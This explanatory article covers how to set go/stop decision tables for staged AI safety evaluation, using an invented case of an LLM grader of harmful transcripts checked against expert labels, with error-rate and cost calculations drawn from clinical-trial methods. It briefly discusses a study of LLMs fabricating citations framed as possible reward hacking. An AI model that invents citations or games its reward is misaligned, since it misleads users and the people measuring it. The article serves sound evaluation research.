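# Staged safety programmes and pre-specified decision tables: how go or no-go rules for further calibration work are set

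## What is a staged safety programme, and what does its decision table contain?

A staged safety programme is a series of tests in which the result of each determines whether, and in what form, the next one runs. Safety research on artificial intelligence (AI) often starts with a measurement that takes few resources and moves to a more demanding one only if the early results justify it. The point between two stages is called a gate. There, someone compares a result with a threshold and decides whether to begin the next stage ("go") or not ("stop").

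A decision table is a list that assigns one action to every result a stage could produce. The people who run the programme write it before they see any results. If they also record it with a date that outsiders can check, they have pre-registered it. Clinical researchers use a similar tool, called progression criteria, for pilots, the small first studies that help them design or justify larger ones. Wilson, Hudson and Brown (2024), in *Three-outcome designs for external pilot trials with progression criteria*, describe these criteria as a rule that maps pilot data to an outcome such as stop or go. The researchers compare a statistic, usually an estimate of a quantity of interest, with a threshold.

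The gate that controls the most spending is often the one before calibration, the work that establishes how a cheap measurement relates to the quantity of interest. For example, a program that grades an AI system's output is usually a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind a chatbot, with written instructions on what to look for. It can label thousands of texts overnight, but nobody knows how far to trust the labels until someone has compared enough of them with experts' judgements.

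*Dear Algo* (2026), a paper on a search and recommendation system that uses an LLM to judge relevance, treats validation as applying to the complete instrument: the model and its version, prompt, rubric, scale, decoding settings and threshold. A team that rewrites the prompt therefore has a new instrument to validate. Good agreement on yes-or-no labels also does not calibrate a numeric score. If a grader matches the experts when it calls everything above 0.5 harmful, a score of 0.9 does not necessarily mean a 90% chance of harm, and a cut-off of 0.8 may not work as well.

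Calibration is often the expensive stage because people do most of it. Machine time can be almost free. Zhu and Zhang (2026), in *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, tested whether LLMs that judge other models' work give stable readings, and one of their runs made 3,312 calls to language models for 1.74 yuan. Human judgement costs more. For *PPTBench* (2026), a benchmark on which coding agents rebuild slides, three annotators each labelled 200 cases independently, giving the developers 600 human judgements with which to select and check one automated judge. Studies with less labour available use fewer annotators. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, supplied every human label in the validation alone and lists the lack of a second annotator as a limitation.

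Expert labels are only one form of calibration. A score on a test of a dangerous skill means little without a human baseline, which comes from giving the same test to people of known training. A claim that a system helps novices do harm needs a trial in which some novices have the system and others do not. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) lists recruitment, payment, ethics oversight and data collection time as factors that slow any study with human participants. One more run with an AI agent, by contrast, takes seconds and costs cents.

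So the people at this gate have to judge whether the cheap measurement has shown enough promise to justify the human work. They could make a false go decision, which means paying for a large study of an instrument that did not warrant one, or a false stop decision, which means abandoning an instrument that would have been worth the cost.

### An example with 50 transcripts

Suppose that a laboratory has an automated grader that reads transcripts of conversations with an AI system and labels each one harmful or not harmful. The laboratory would like to use it on a large scale, and a proper calibration study would be expensive. In stage 1, therefore, experts label the same 50 transcripts as the grader, and the team counts the disagreements. The case and its numbers are invented. This is the decision table:

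| Result of stage 1 | Decision | Action | What the programme skips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 7 disagreements | Go | Commission the large calibration study | The repair and the repeat |
| 8 to 10 disagreements | Repair and repeat once | Repair the named fault and run the stage again on 50 fresh transcripts; on the repeat, anything but a "go" counts as a stop | The large study, unless the repeat gives a "go" |
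| 11 or more disagreements | Stop | End the programme for the grader in its present form | The repair, the repeat and the large study |
| Expert labels missing | Invalid | None: the run decides nothing | Nothing yet; the programme stays at the gate |

Seven disagreements in 50 is 14 per cent, and eleven is 22 per cent. Whether those are good thresholds depends on how likely the rule is to pass a poor grader or reject a sound one. Whether the table's layout is sound does not depend on the numbers chosen. Its rows cover every count from 0 to 50, as well as a run that produced no proper count. The table is still incomplete because several of its words can be read in more than one way.

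### What a complete table fixes

"Disagreement", the first of those words, can mean a difference in the label or in the reasons for it. Two experts may both pass a text and still see different faults in it. Of the 52 cases that all three *PPTBench* annotators passed, they listed exactly the same set of faults in only 9. If the 50-transcript table does not define a disagreement as a difference in the harmful-or-not label, a team with too many disagreements can report agreement on the grounds that the grader and the experts mostly pointed to the same passages. A team that dislikes the grader can count a transcript against it because it gave the wrong reason for the right label.

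Zhu and Zhang show how much a result can depend on the choice of measure. They sent an LLM 100 requests to rank ten candidate solutions, then sent byte-identical requests a day later. The complete ranking was unchanged in 78 cases and the top candidate in 95, while 98.6 per cent of the pairwise orderings within the rankings were preserved. Zhu and Zhang had fixed the complete ranking as the measure and 99 per cent as the threshold, so the instrument failed. The other two figures also fall short of 99 per cent, but either would have let a reader describe the instrument as nearly stable. They recommend fixing the measure at the level of detail that the later conclusion will need. A stable top candidate is therefore enough for a programme that will use only that candidate, but not for one that will use the whole ranking.

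The measure should also specify the mix of cases, so the table should state how many of the 50 transcripts are to be harmful, or how the team will draw them. If only 5 are harmful, a grader that labels every transcript harmless disagrees with the experts five times and earns a "go" without detecting anything. A similar problem arose when Naboulsi studied how often language models invent citations, using an LLM with web search to check whether each cited work exists. The pre-registered gate required the checking system to agree with blind human labels on at least 90 per cent of a sample, and on 50 citations it reached 96 per cent. But 88 per cent of those citations were real, so a checker that answered "real" every time would have come within two points of the gate. Naboulsi then drew a second sample of 150 citations with more fabrications in it. There the system scored 71.9 per cent after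 weighting, against 54.6 per cent for always answering "real", which is much better evidence that it can tell real citations from invented ones. The samples differ too much for the fall from 96 to 71.9 per cent to mean that the system got worse.

The decision also depends on the denominator, the set of cases that enter the count. Automated graders sometimes return no usable answer. The grader might give no label for 4 of the 50 transcripts and disagree with the experts on 7 of the other 46. If the team drops the four blanks, the count is 7 and the decision is "go", but if it treats them as disagreements, the count is 11 and the decision is "stop". Both choices are defensible, so the same data can fall on either side of the table's middle row. Under Vaccaro's template for pre-registering experiments with AI agents, researchers state beforehand what they will do with refused, malformed or filtered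 responses, and which version of an LLM judge they will use with which prompt.

Naboulsi's plan illustrates how much such a rule has to cover. It counts whole answers rather than individual citations. An answer with no citations counts as free of fabrication, because declining to cite is honest. The main analysis excludes answers whose citations nobody can verify, and a second, pre-registered analysis counts those citations as fabricated. The exclusion removed 355 of 43,200 answers, and both analyses led to the same conclusions. In a sample of 50, excluding even a few answers could more easily change the result.

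Missing expert labels need stricter treatment than missing grader labels, because without them there is nothing to compare the grader with. Under Zhu and Zhang's rules for one of their gates, a missing label invalidates the measurement and its paired partner, and nobody may fill the gap with an estimate. The fourth row of the transcript table applies the same rule to the whole run. This could let a team escape a bad result. If the team has already counted 12 disagreements when someone notices two missing expert labels, the run is invalid and the "stop" no longer applies, although no possible value of the two labels could have brought the count below 11. Checking that all 50 expert labels exist before anyone compares them with the grader's prevents this.

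Panossian (2026), in *Does the way we write a theory change the program an LLM builds from it?*, put the validity check first in an experiment on how the format of a text affects the program that a language model writes from it. The plan allowed three verdicts. A run that broke an integrity rule was invalid and supported no scientific conclusion. A valid run was "supported" if it met every criterion and "not supported" if it missed any. Panossian put validity first because scoring a corrupted run yields numbers that look like a negative result but are not evidence of one.

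Even so, the plan did not settle what "invalid" meant. It listed thirteen validity checks for each half of the experiment, including whether every sample had run on the first attempt. In the second half, three runs timed out while the software was verifying stored files and had to be repeated, so the check failed and the software logged "INVALID". Panossian nevertheless reports the half as valid, arguing that the check describes the history of the run and not the content of the data. A fresh comparison of 1,280 file fingerprints found no mismatch. The argument is reasonable, and the hypothesis failed even with the half counted as valid, but Panossian had to make the argument after the results were in.

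The transcript table has a similar minor conflict between two rules. Any result other than a "go" on the repeat run counts as a stop, but a run with missing expert labels is supposed to lead to no decision, and the repeat could itself have missing labels. Panossian's ordering resolves this by checking validity first. An invalid repeat has no result yet, so the stop rule does not apply to it. The table should include this ordering and a limit on the number of invalid runs, since the team could otherwise keep producing them and never reach a decision.

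The inconclusive band lies between "go" and "stop", and here it covers 8 to 10 disagreements. Wilson and colleagues find three purposes for such a band in the literature on clinical pilots, where it is the amber category in a traffic-light system. It can reduce the risk that chance variation near a single threshold leads to the wrong decision, allow other evidence and other people to inform a borderline decision, or give researchers room to fix a problem before the main study. These purposes call for different actions (collecting more data, holding a meeting, fixing the problem), so a band with no specified action gives little guidance on what to do next. If the table labels 9 disagreements only as "borderline", the grader's developers will treat the result as nearly a success, while sceptics will treat it as nearly a failure.

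The example uses its band for repair, on three conditions. First, the team must be able to name the fault, which might be that the grader's instructions do not cover transcripts in which the AI system refuses a request and then half-answers it. If nobody can identify a fault that explains the disagreements, there is nothing to repair, and the table should make that case a stop. Second, the repeat must use fresh transcripts, because a grader adjusted to fit 50 transcripts will do well on those 50 whether or not it does well on others. Third, the team may repeat only once, since a grader given enough attempts will eventually pass by luck. Wilson and colleagues likewise suggest a second pilot when researchers propose an adjustment they had not foreseen, to check that it works as expected. The team can write down repairs for foreseeable faults in advance. In Vaccaro's example of a pilot, the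 researchers lengthen the context by 500 tokens (short units of text) if accuracy falls below 20 per cent, and switch to harder items from a reserve set if it rises above 90 per cent.

A single count of disagreements can hide the errors that matter most, so many tables need more than one criterion. Suppose 10 of the 50 transcripts are harmful, and the grader misses 5 of them and raises one false alarm. With 6 disagreements, the result is a "go", even though the grader missed half the harmful transcripts. A second criterion, such as a limit of 2 missed harmful transcripts, would catch this, but only if the table also states how the two combine. Otherwise the team can report that the grader met its main criterion and call the other one secondary. The usual rule is that every criterion must be met. In Zhu and Zhang's first gate, the instrument passed four of the five parts, one by a wide margin,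 but failed the fifth, so the whole gate failed. Panossian's plan stated that no criterion carried extra weight and that a good result on one could not make up for a poor result on another.

Under the all-must-pass rule, each added criterion gives a sound instrument another chance to fail. The rule is also ambiguous when there is an inconclusive band. If the total count falls in "go" and the missed transcripts fall in "repair", the instrument has neither passed every criterion nor failed one. The simplest solution is to act on the worse of the two results.

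A table also has to name the people who apply it. The example involves at least three decisions: whether the run is valid, what the fault is, and whether to fund the large study. The grader's developers have an interest in all three. Suppose the count is 8 and a developer notices that one expert seems to have ticked the wrong box. Correcting the slip would reduce the count to 7. The correction may be right, but nobody is looking as hard for slips among the 42 agreements, where one would count against the grader. A table can address this by requiring that the experts' labels be final before anyone sees the grader's, and that someone outside the development team settle disputes. The funder should be involved early too. Wilson and colleagues report the recommendation that researchers agree progression criteria with the study's funder at the protocol stage, and they cite the observation that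 teams with a strict stop-or-go rule sometimes override it when the result is borderline. The table should therefore specify who may override the rule and on what grounds.

The last item in a decision table is the action, including what the programme will not do. "Stop" is a weak instruction if it still allows a smaller calibration study, or a new grader with the same prompt and a different name. Zhu and Zhang had a fallback, a different way of reading the model's judgement, but under their rules a failed gate did not trigger it, and they did not use it. In the transcript example, the last column of the table rules out the repair and the repeat, as well as the large study, after a "stop". Without that column, a team with 11 disagreements could use the repair that the table reserves for 8 to 10.

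### Measuring further, judging safety and deciding on release

The transcript table is used only to decide whether to spend more on measurement. It doesn't determine whether the AI system is safe or whether to release it. These three questions are easy to confuse because the same people often discuss them in the same meeting, and because the word "stop" can sound like a verdict on any of them.

Suppose that the grader has already read 10,000 transcripts from a new system and labelled 20 of them harmful, and that stage 1 then produces 14 disagreements, so the programme stops. The "stop" means that the grader is not worth developing in its present form, but the laboratory has learned very little about the system. It can no longer rely on the reassuring figure of 20, and it has no other estimate. The true number could be far higher if the disagreements are mostly harmful transcripts that the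 grader passed, or lower if they are mostly false alarms.

A "go" doesn't measure safety either. The grader might disagree with the experts on only 3 of the 50 transcripts while the experts themselves label 30 of the 50 harmful. The grader would then qualify for its calibration study, but the number of harmful transcripts may be alarming, depending on how the team chose the sample.

Zhu and Zhang set out to learn whether an LLM can estimate, from part of a worked solution, how likely the solution is to reach the right answer. Both attempts stopped at the gates for the instrument, so they never tested that idea and do not report it as refuted. They add that their results do not assess the quality of any provider's service.

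The decision to release depends on more factors than either of the other decisions. The people responsible have to consider what safeguards surround the system, what good it would do, what the law requires and how much uncertainty they will accept. A failed grader affects this decision only if they were counting on its figures, because they then lack evidence they expected to have. They can ask experts to read a sample of transcripts directly, put a different grader through stage 1 under a new table, or wait. The rules on release determine whether it may go ahead without the evidence, so the calibration table should not be taken to decide this by default.

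An easy way to guard against the confusion is to agree on the wording of each verdict in advance. Panossian's plan fixed the sentence that the published paper could use for each possible verdict. The transcript table could include a column for this wording. Beside "stop" it would read, "The grader in its present form did not match the experts closely enough to justify a calibration study." Nobody could then shorten the verdict to "testing found no cause for concern".

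## How are the thresholds set?

The team wants to know how often the grader would disagree with the experts across all the transcripts it might read, but the sample of 50 gives only a rough estimate. A grader that disagrees 10 per cent of the time will average 5 disagreements in 50 transcripts, but one sample may contain 2 and another 9. Any cut-off will therefore pass some poor graders and reject some good ones. The team decides how often it can tolerate each mistake, then looks for a sample size and a cut-off that keep both within those limits.

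### From two true values to a cut-off

The team first names one true value that would justify the next stage and one that would not. For example, the laboratory might decide that a grader with 90 per cent true agreement would justify the large calibration study and one with 75 per cent would not. Drug developers use a similar pair. Frewer, Mitchell and colleagues (2016), in *Decision‐making in early clinical drug development*, calculate their criteria for "go" and "stop" from a target value and a lower reference value. Frewer's 2018 presentation on how AstraZeneca applies the method, *Decision Making in Early Clinical Development*, defines the target as the desired level of performance and the lower reference value as the minimal level.

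Choosing the two values is harder when the quantity is new. Wilson and colleagues note that a drug's effect has a natural "poor" value, no improvement on standard care, but a measure such as the share of patients who keep to their treatment has none. They suggest starting with the borderline value at which the team would most like to pause, then deciding how far on either side the clear cases lie. For the grader, the borderline is 82.5 per cent and the clear cases are 7.5 points on either side.

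The cut-offs that the team applies to its data differ from these true values, which nobody observes. *Awareness and use of quantitative decision-making methods in pharmaceutical development* (2022) describes a cancer trial whose planners wanted a drug to lengthen the median time before the disease progressed from 10 months to 14.6, and took 12 months as the lower reference value. The 14.6 and 12 months correspond to hazard ratios of 0.68 and 0.83. A hazard ratio compares how fast the disease progresses with and without the drug, and lower is better. The rule was to stop if the observed ratio was 0.86 or above, a limit the planners had derived from the two true values and the error rates they would accept.

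The laboratory next chooses those error rates. *BOP2-DC* (2021), a design for early cancer trials, defines the false go rate as the probability of a "go" when the true effect equals the futile value, and the false no-go rate as the probability of a "no go" when the true effect equals the target. Suppose the laboratory will accept a false go rate of 5 per cent and a false stop rate of 15 per cent, and that, for now, anything other than a "go" counts as a stop.

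The team can then work out the cut-off. If the grader truly disagrees with the experts on a fraction d of transcripts, the probability of at most c disagreements in a sample of n is

P(go) = Σ C(n, k) × dᵏ × (1 − d)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over k = 0, 1, …, c

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n transcripts are the disagreements. With n = 50 and c = 7, a good grader (d = 0.10) gets a "go" with probability 87.8 per cent and a poor one (d = 0.25) with probability 4.5 per cent. The false stop rate is therefore 12.2 per cent, and both errors are within their limits. With a cut-off of 6, the rule would reject 23 per cent of good graders. With a cut-off of 8, it would pass 9.2 per cent of poor ones. Trying other values of n shows that 50 is the smallest sample that meets both limits.

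Stricter limits on the false go and false stop rates require more transcripts. Lewis, Bromley and colleagues (2021), in *Determining sample size for progression criteria for pragmatic pilot RCTs*, treat the criteria for a clinical pilot as a statistical test and give a table of sample sizes that includes the pair 75 and 90 per cent. At a false go rate of 5 per cent, they require 45 cases to pass a good candidate at least 80 per cent of the time, 55 cases for 90 per cent and 70 for 95 per cent. For the same pair, Frewer's table accepts a false go rate of 20 per cent and a false stop rate of 10 per cent, and requires 35 cases with no inconclusive band. With the false stop rate at 10 per cent, cutting the false go rate from 20 to 5 per cent therefore takes 20 more cases.

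Adding cases does not always help, because the cut-off must be a whole number of disagreements. The 55-case design allows at most 8 disagreements. With 56 cases, a cut-off of 8 rejects 10.3 per cent of good graders and a cut-off of 9 passes 7.8 per cent of poor ones, so no cut-off meets both limits. Frewer shows the same effect in a trial with a target response rate of 25 per cent, where going from 15 patients to 16 lowers the chance of a correct "go" from 76 to 59.5 per cent. His table therefore lists the sample size from which the rule stays acceptable however many more patients join, rather than the first size that works.

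With small samples, it also matters how the rule treats a result exactly on the line. Wilson and colleagues consider a pilot with 15 participants and a threshold of 9 who keep to their treatment, where a true rate of 50 per cent is poor and 70 per cent is promising. If exactly 9 counts as a "go", the binomial formula gives a false go rate of 30 per cent and a false stop rate of 13 per cent. If a "go" needs more than 9, the rates are 15 and 28 per cent. (Wilson and colleagues report 28 per cent for both, which matches neither reading.)

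A percentage threshold means little without its sample size. Allowing 7 disagreements in 50 sets the threshold at 14 per cent. A team with less money might keep roughly the same percentage and allow 3 in 20. A good grader would still pass 87 per cent of the time, but a poor one would pass 23 per cent of the time, five times as often as with a sample of 50.

Teams can also err by using the true values themselves as cut-offs. Lewis and colleagues put the edge of their green zone at the acceptable true value. A pilot whose true rate is exactly at that edge will land in the green zone only about half the time, since its estimate is as likely to fall below the edge as above it. The 90 per cent in their sample-size table applies to a lower cut-off, inside the amber zone, where the result becomes statistically significant. If the transcript team required 90 per cent observed agreement (at most 5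 disagreements), a grader with 90 per cent true agreement would pass only 62 per cent of the time.

### The operating characteristic

The calculation so far covers only two true values, but the grader may have any other. Manufacturers face the same problem when they inspect goods. As *Attribute Sampling Plans* explains, an inspection plan sets how many items to sample and the largest number of defective ones at which the batch still passes, called the acceptance number. The transcript rule is such a plan, with a sample of 50 and an acceptance number of 7. A plan's operating characteristic (OC) curve shows the probability of acceptance for each true share of defects. *Using OC curves to balance cost and risk* describes how inspectors set this curve by choosing an acceptable quality, a rejectable quality, and a risk for each side. The producer bears the risk that inspectors reject a good batch,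 and the consumer bears the risk that they accept a bad one. At the laboratory, the producer corresponds to the grader's developers and the consumer to whoever pays for the calibration study.

The table below gives the operating characteristic of the transcript rule, including the inconclusive band of 8 to 10 disagreements. The last column adds the one repeat the rule allows, assuming the repair changes nothing.

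| True disagreement rate | Go (0 to 7) | Repair and repeat (8 to 10) | Stop (11 or more) | Go at the first or second attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99.7% | 0.3% | under 0.1% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 87.8% | 11.3% | 0.9% | 97.7% |
| 15% | 51.9% | 36.1% | 12.0% | 70.6% |
| 20% | 19.0% | 39.3% | 41.6% | 26.5% |
| 25% | 4.5% | 21.7% | 73.8% | 5.5% |
| 30% | 0.7% | 7.2% | 92.1% | 0.8% |

The difficult cases are in the middle rows, where a grader with a true disagreement rate of 15 per cent has about an even chance of an immediate "go". The laboratory has not said whether it wants such a grader, and it cannot get the answer from the rule. If 85 per cent agreement is enough to justify the calibration study, the rule should not have been designed around 90 per cent.

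These figures assume that the transcripts are independent and that each has the same chance of a disagreement. If the 50 transcripts come from ten long conversations, disagreements will cluster and both error rates will be higher than the table shows. The formula also accounts only for random sampling error. *A modelling framework for improved design and decision-making in drug development* (Wiklund, 2019) distinguishes a drug's true effect within a trial from its true effect in ordinary patients. It models the link between them as a correlation, which is low for animal studies and high for late trials. Similarly, a grader could agree with the experts on the sampled kind of transcript but do badly on the kind that matters, and adding more transcripts from the same source would not reveal this.

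### What an inconclusive band costs

The last column of the table comes from a short calculation. A grader can get a "go" at once, or it can land in the band and then get a "go" on the repeat:

P(go in the end) = P(go) + P(band) × P(go)

The probability of a "go" is 0.878 + 0.113 × 0.878 = 0.977 for a good grader and 0.045 + 0.217 × 0.045 = 0.055 for a poor one. The repeat cuts the false stop rate from 12.2 to 2.3 per cent and raises the false go rate by one percentage point. If the repair works, the rule does better still, because a "go" is the correct result for a grader that has become good.

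The result is this favourable because the repeat uses fresh data. In the general formula given by Wilson and colleagues, the full false go rate is the chance of an immediate false go, plus the chance that a poor candidate lands in the band multiplied by the chance that people then wrongly decide to continue. If the laboratory replaces the repeat with a meeting without new information, and the decision is no better than a coin toss, the false go rate is 4.5 per cent plus half of 21.7 per cent, or 15.4 per cent. If everyone at the meeting wants to continue, it is 26.2 per cent. *Awareness and use of quantitative decision-making methods in pharmaceutical development* reports a similar concern about the cancer trial, where the risk of a wrong conclusion was higher in the "consider" zone even though the team reviewed additional data.

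Some statisticians have argued that adding a third outcome, a pause, to a stop-or-go rule reduces the number of participants needed. For true rates of 50 and 70 per cent, the method Sargent and colleagues designed for cancer trials needs 42 participants, compared with 53 for a plain stop-or-go rule, but it counts only immediate errors. Wilson and colleagues, who adapt the design, also count errors made after a pause, and the reduction then disappears unless people decide well at that point. In their calculation, going from 52 participants to 41 requires the eventual decision after a pause to be right 80 per cent of the time. If a team counts on that accuracy and the decisions turn out to be guesses, error rates planned at 5 and 10 per cent become 9.4 and 18.8 per cent. Wilson and colleagues recommend assuming that the decision after a pause will be a guess.

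A band wide enough to be useful requires an even larger sample. If the true rate is exactly halfway between poor and promising, a team may want the pilot to end in a pause rather than a firm answer. Limiting the chance of a firm answer in that case to 40 per cent raises the sample from 52 to 98. If a pause leads to a repair and then straight to the main study, the pilot needs 275 participants when the repair is known to add 12.5 percentage points, and 620 when it is known only to add between 10 and 15. The lower cut-off has to move down to avoid stopping a candidate that the repair would rescue, while the upper one has to stay high. With such a wide gap between the cut-offs, only a very large sample can keep the errors small.

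The transcript rule avoids most of this cost by retesting the repaired grader before anyone pays for the calibration study. If 40 per cent of graders are good and the rest are poor, about 17.5 per cent of all graders fall in the band, so retesting adds fewer than nine transcripts per programme on average.

In drug development, the inconclusive zone often follows from two confidence requirements, so the team doesn't have to set it separately. Under the rule in Frewer's presentation, the decision is "stop" if the team is at least 90 per cent confident that the drug falls short of the target. Otherwise, it is "go" if the team is at least 80 per cent confident that the drug beats the lower reference value, and "consider" if not. A precise result between the two values can meet both requirements, and the rule then gives "stop". Abellan, Bonnet and colleagues (2022), in *Implementation and practical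 aspects of quantitative decision-making in clinical drug development*, point out that a team could also assign this case to "go" or give it a label of its own. They advise against calling it "consider", because the same word would then mean both that the team knows too little and that it knows the drug is mediocre.

Frewer calculates the chance of a "consider" result at each reference value, and treats 30 per cent as unacceptable. A team should check this chance because it can be high even when the error rates are as planned. In one of his examples, a standard sample-size formula with a false go rate of 20 per cent and a false stop rate of 10 per cent gives a trial with 126 events (patients whose disease has progressed or who have died). Under the three-outcome rule, a drug at the lower reference value would then have a 37.2 per cent chance of landing in the "consider" zone, which would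 leave the team without a decision.

By this standard, the transcript rule is acceptable at its two reference values, where 11.3 and 21.7 per cent of graders fall in the band. Between those values, the share rises to nearly 40 per cent. In Abellan and colleagues' example, an Alzheimer's disease trial, the chance of "consider" stays below 30 per cent for every true effect. The higher share need not worry the transcript team if the band is meant to send middling graders for repair, because many of them should then fall in it.

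### What each mistake costs

To decide whether 5 per cent is the right false go rate, a team has to estimate how much it would lose from each kind of mistake. Suppose the calibration study costs 20 units and the pilot costs 2. A good grader is worth 100 units once calibrated, and a poor one is worth nothing. Before the pilot, the laboratory thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that the grader is good and a 60 per cent chance that it is poor.

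Without a pilot, commissioning the study is worth 0.4 × 100 − 20 = 20 on average. With the pilot and the one-shot rule (a "go" at 7 or fewer disagreements and a stop otherwise), the laboratory pays for the study only after a "go":

Value = 0.4 × 0.878 × (100 − 20) − 0.6 × 0.045 × 20 − 2 ≈ 25.5

The pilot therefore gains about 5.5 units, mostly by avoiding studies of poor graders. Parke (2018), in a presentation on drug programmes, calculates the value of a two-stage programme in the same form. He multiplies the revenue by the chance of passing both stages, subtracts the cost of the first stage, and then subtracts the cost of the second stage multiplied by the chance of reaching it.

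The probability that a "go" is right also depends on the prior chance that the grader is good, here 40 per cent. Under the one-shot rule, about 38 per cent of pilots end in a "go", and 93 per cent of those concern good graders. If only one grader in ten were good, the same rule with the same error rates would be right in just 68 per cent of its "go" decisions. Abellan and colleagues recommend reporting both the error rates at fixed true values and the averages over what the team believes.

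With prices attached, the laboratory can compare cut-offs directly:

| Largest count that gives a "go" | Good graders passed | Poor graders passed | Value of the programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 77.0% | 1.9% | 22.4 |
| 7 | 87.8% | 4.5% | 25.5 |
| 8 | 94.2% | 9.2% | 27.0 |
| 9 | 97.5% | 16.4% | 27.3 |
| 10 | 99.1% | 26.2% | 26.6 |

The best single cut-off is 9, which passes 16.4 per cent of poor graders. A false stop loses 80 units and a false go loses 20, so a rule designed mainly to prevent false goes guards against the smaller loss. A cut-off of 7 is best only if a false go loses between about 74 and 222 units. The loss might be that large if a poor grader that reached the calibration study had a fair chance of passing it and being put into use. The repair band is another way to recover most of the loss. If the repair uses no units and the repeat uses another 2, the original table is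 worth 28.2 units, more than any single cut-off.

Wiklund simulated a cancer drug programme, including later trials and eventual sales. The project team had proposed to continue if at least 8 of 40 patients responded to the drug, but he found that requiring only 5 responders would raise the programme's expected value by about 13 per cent. The size of the gain deserves some caution because the example is an anonymised and slightly modified version of a real project, and Wiklund works for the company whose software ran the simulation. Like the transcript calculation, his result supports a lenient early gate when success is worth much more than the next test costs.

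With these costs and the 7-disagreement rule, a pilot is worth running only if the prior chance of a good grader is between about 4 and 59 per cent. Below that range the laboratory does better to drop the grader, and above it to commission the calibration study at once. At a prior of 80 per cent, for example, going straight to the study is worth 60 units and running the pilot first is worth 54. The pilot loses about 7.8 units on average when it rejects good graders by chance, saves only about 3.8 by preventing studies of poor ones, and itself costs 2. A cut-off of 10 would raise the value of running the pilot first to 60.4, only 0.4 more than going straight to the study. At the original prior of 40 per cent, the one-shot rule is worth using only if the pilot costs less than about 7.5 units. If the laboratory would commission the study whatever the count, the pilot is not worth running at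 any price.

The calculation's weak point is its inputs. The 40 per cent prior is a guess, and people may disagree about what a calibrated grader is for, and so about whether it is worth 100. The calculation is still useful with rough figures because it shows which guesses the decision depends on. For example, a team doesn't need to agree whether the prior is 20 or 50 per cent, since the pilot is worth running in both cases.

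### Several gates in a row

A rule that rejects few good graders at one gate can reject many over a whole programme. If a good grader passes each of four independent gates 87.8 per cent of the time, it passes all four only 0.878⁴ = 59 per cent of the time, so the programme would lose about two good graders in five. The same arithmetic applies when a single gate has several criteria that must all be met. Lewis and colleagues calculate that a sound trial with a 90 per cent chance of meeting each of three independent criteria meets all three 73 per cent of the time, and that with five criteria at 80 per cent each, it meets them all 33 per cent of the time.

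One fix is to make each gate more reliable. To pass a good candidate through four gates 90 per cent of the time, each gate must pass it 97.4 per cent of the time, and the transcript rule, with its one repeat, just reaches that rate. The other fix is to loosen the gates, because four strict gates stop poor candidates far more often than necessary. With a cut-off of 10 at each gate, a good grader gets through all four 96 per cent of the time, and a grader that is poor at every gate gets through only 0.5 per cent of the time. Loosening the gates works only if a poor grader is poor at all of them. If the gates test different things, such as different languages, only one gate can catch a grader that fails in one language, and a loose gate lets it through 26 per cent of the time. Criteria that check for different faults therefore each need to be strict.

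Real gates are seldom independent. When two gates share data, a candidate that does well by chance at the first tends to do well at the second too, so the errors add up more slowly. In Frewer's example, the final analysis alone would stop a good drug 10 per cent of the time. Adding an earlier look at the same trial, with its own 10 per cent risk, raises the total to 15.2 per cent, compared with 19 per cent for two independent gates. But the early look also stops a drug with no effect 68.6 per cent of the time, before the trial has spent its full budget.

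### Finding a threshold by simulation

The binomial formula works for the transcript rule because the rule is simple, with only one look at 50 transcripts. Suppose instead that the experts label ten transcripts at a time and the team says "go" as soon as the running disagreement rate is 14 per cent or less. At the first look this means at most 1 disagreement in 10, which a poor grader achieves 24 per cent of the time. Each later look gives it another chance to pass, so a cut-off that was safe for one look is far too lenient for five.

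Granholm, Jensen and colleagues (2025), in *Designing and evaluating advanced adaptive randomised clinical trials*, deal with much more complicated versions of this problem. Their main example is a trial that compares three treatments in up to 10,000 patients. Researchers first analyse the results when 500 patients have data, then after every further 250. At each analysis, the trial can drop a treatment, stop altogether or assign more patients to the treatments that look better. No simple formula gives the error rates of such a design, so planners have to simulate it.

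To apply this method to the transcripts, the team writes a program that simulates a grader with a true disagreement rate of 25 per cent, draws its transcripts, applies the complete rule and records the decision. The program repeats this 10,000 times, and the share of "go" decisions is the false go rate. If that rate is too high, the team tightens the cut-offs and reruns the program until it is acceptable. The team then gives the simulated grader a true rate of 10 per cent and checks how often the same rule stops it. With 10,000 runs, a false go rate near 5 per cent is accurate to within about half a percentage point. The program can also include factors that the formula leaves out, such as transcripts from the same conversation, occasional mistakes by the experts or a repair that works half the time.

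A simulation covers only the cases the team thinks to include. Granholm and colleagues advise running several scenarios, starting with one in which the treatments do not differ, and varying the assumptions to see whether the conclusions hold. For a grader, one scenario should be unfavourable, such as one where it agrees with the experts on all the easy transcripts but misses half the harmful ones.

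Simulation also lets a team base the gate on a different quantity, such as the predicted result of the next stage. Abellan and colleagues describe a rule under which a drug goes on if the early data imply more than a 70 per cent chance that the later trial will succeed, and stops if the chance is below 30 per cent. The laboratory would similarly estimate how likely the calibration study is to produce a usable grader. This is closer to what the funder wants to know, but to estimate it the team must have at least a rough design for the calibration study before it starts the pilot.

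### Where the starting values come from

All these methods need two true values and two tolerable error rates, which calculation cannot supply. Teams take them from several sources, some of which support much stronger claims than others.

Many studies set their thresholds at round numbers that other studies have used. *Breaking barriers*, a feasibility study of a tool for spotting harmful drug reactions, requires at least 40 per cent of identified patients to be eligible, 40 per cent of those to consent and 50 per cent to complete their part of a form, and refers to established criteria. Shared thresholds make studies comparable and make it somewhat harder for a team to invent one that suits itself, but they are not evidence that 40 per cent is enough for a particular study. Tolerable error rates are also largely conventions, and they differ between fields. Lewis and colleagues suggest a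 false go rate of 5 per cent, AstraZeneca typically uses 20 per cent, and the Alzheimer's disease example in Abellan and colleagues accepts 30 per cent at the minimum useful effect. Abellan and colleagues would lower the rate where the gate controls a large investment and accept more false goes where patients have few alternatives.

Other teams rely on the judgement of a group. Under the protocol for *A feasibility trial of a psychological intervention for addressing alcohol problems*, the decision is "go" if the study meets most of its core targets and participants find the treatment acceptable, and "stop" if several targets fall clearly short or raise major concerns. The project's management group decides after consulting the people affected. A group can use knowledge that a formula leaves out, and its members may accept a decision more readily if they helped to make it. But nobody can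 calculate the error rates of a rule that depends on an undefined word such as "clearly". Experts are more useful if they state the two true values beforehand and the cut-off is then calculated from them.

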